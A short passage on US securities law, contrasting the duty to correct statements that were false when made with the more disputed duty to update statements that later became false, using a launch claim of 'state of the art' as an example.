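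Securities law may also require a correction. Several federal appeals courts recognise a duty to correct a statement that was wrong when the company made it, if investors may still be relying on it. Courts disagree more about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made but later became false. A launch claim of "state of the art" is usually the second kind, since it stops being true when a rival releases something better, as investors can be expected to know.
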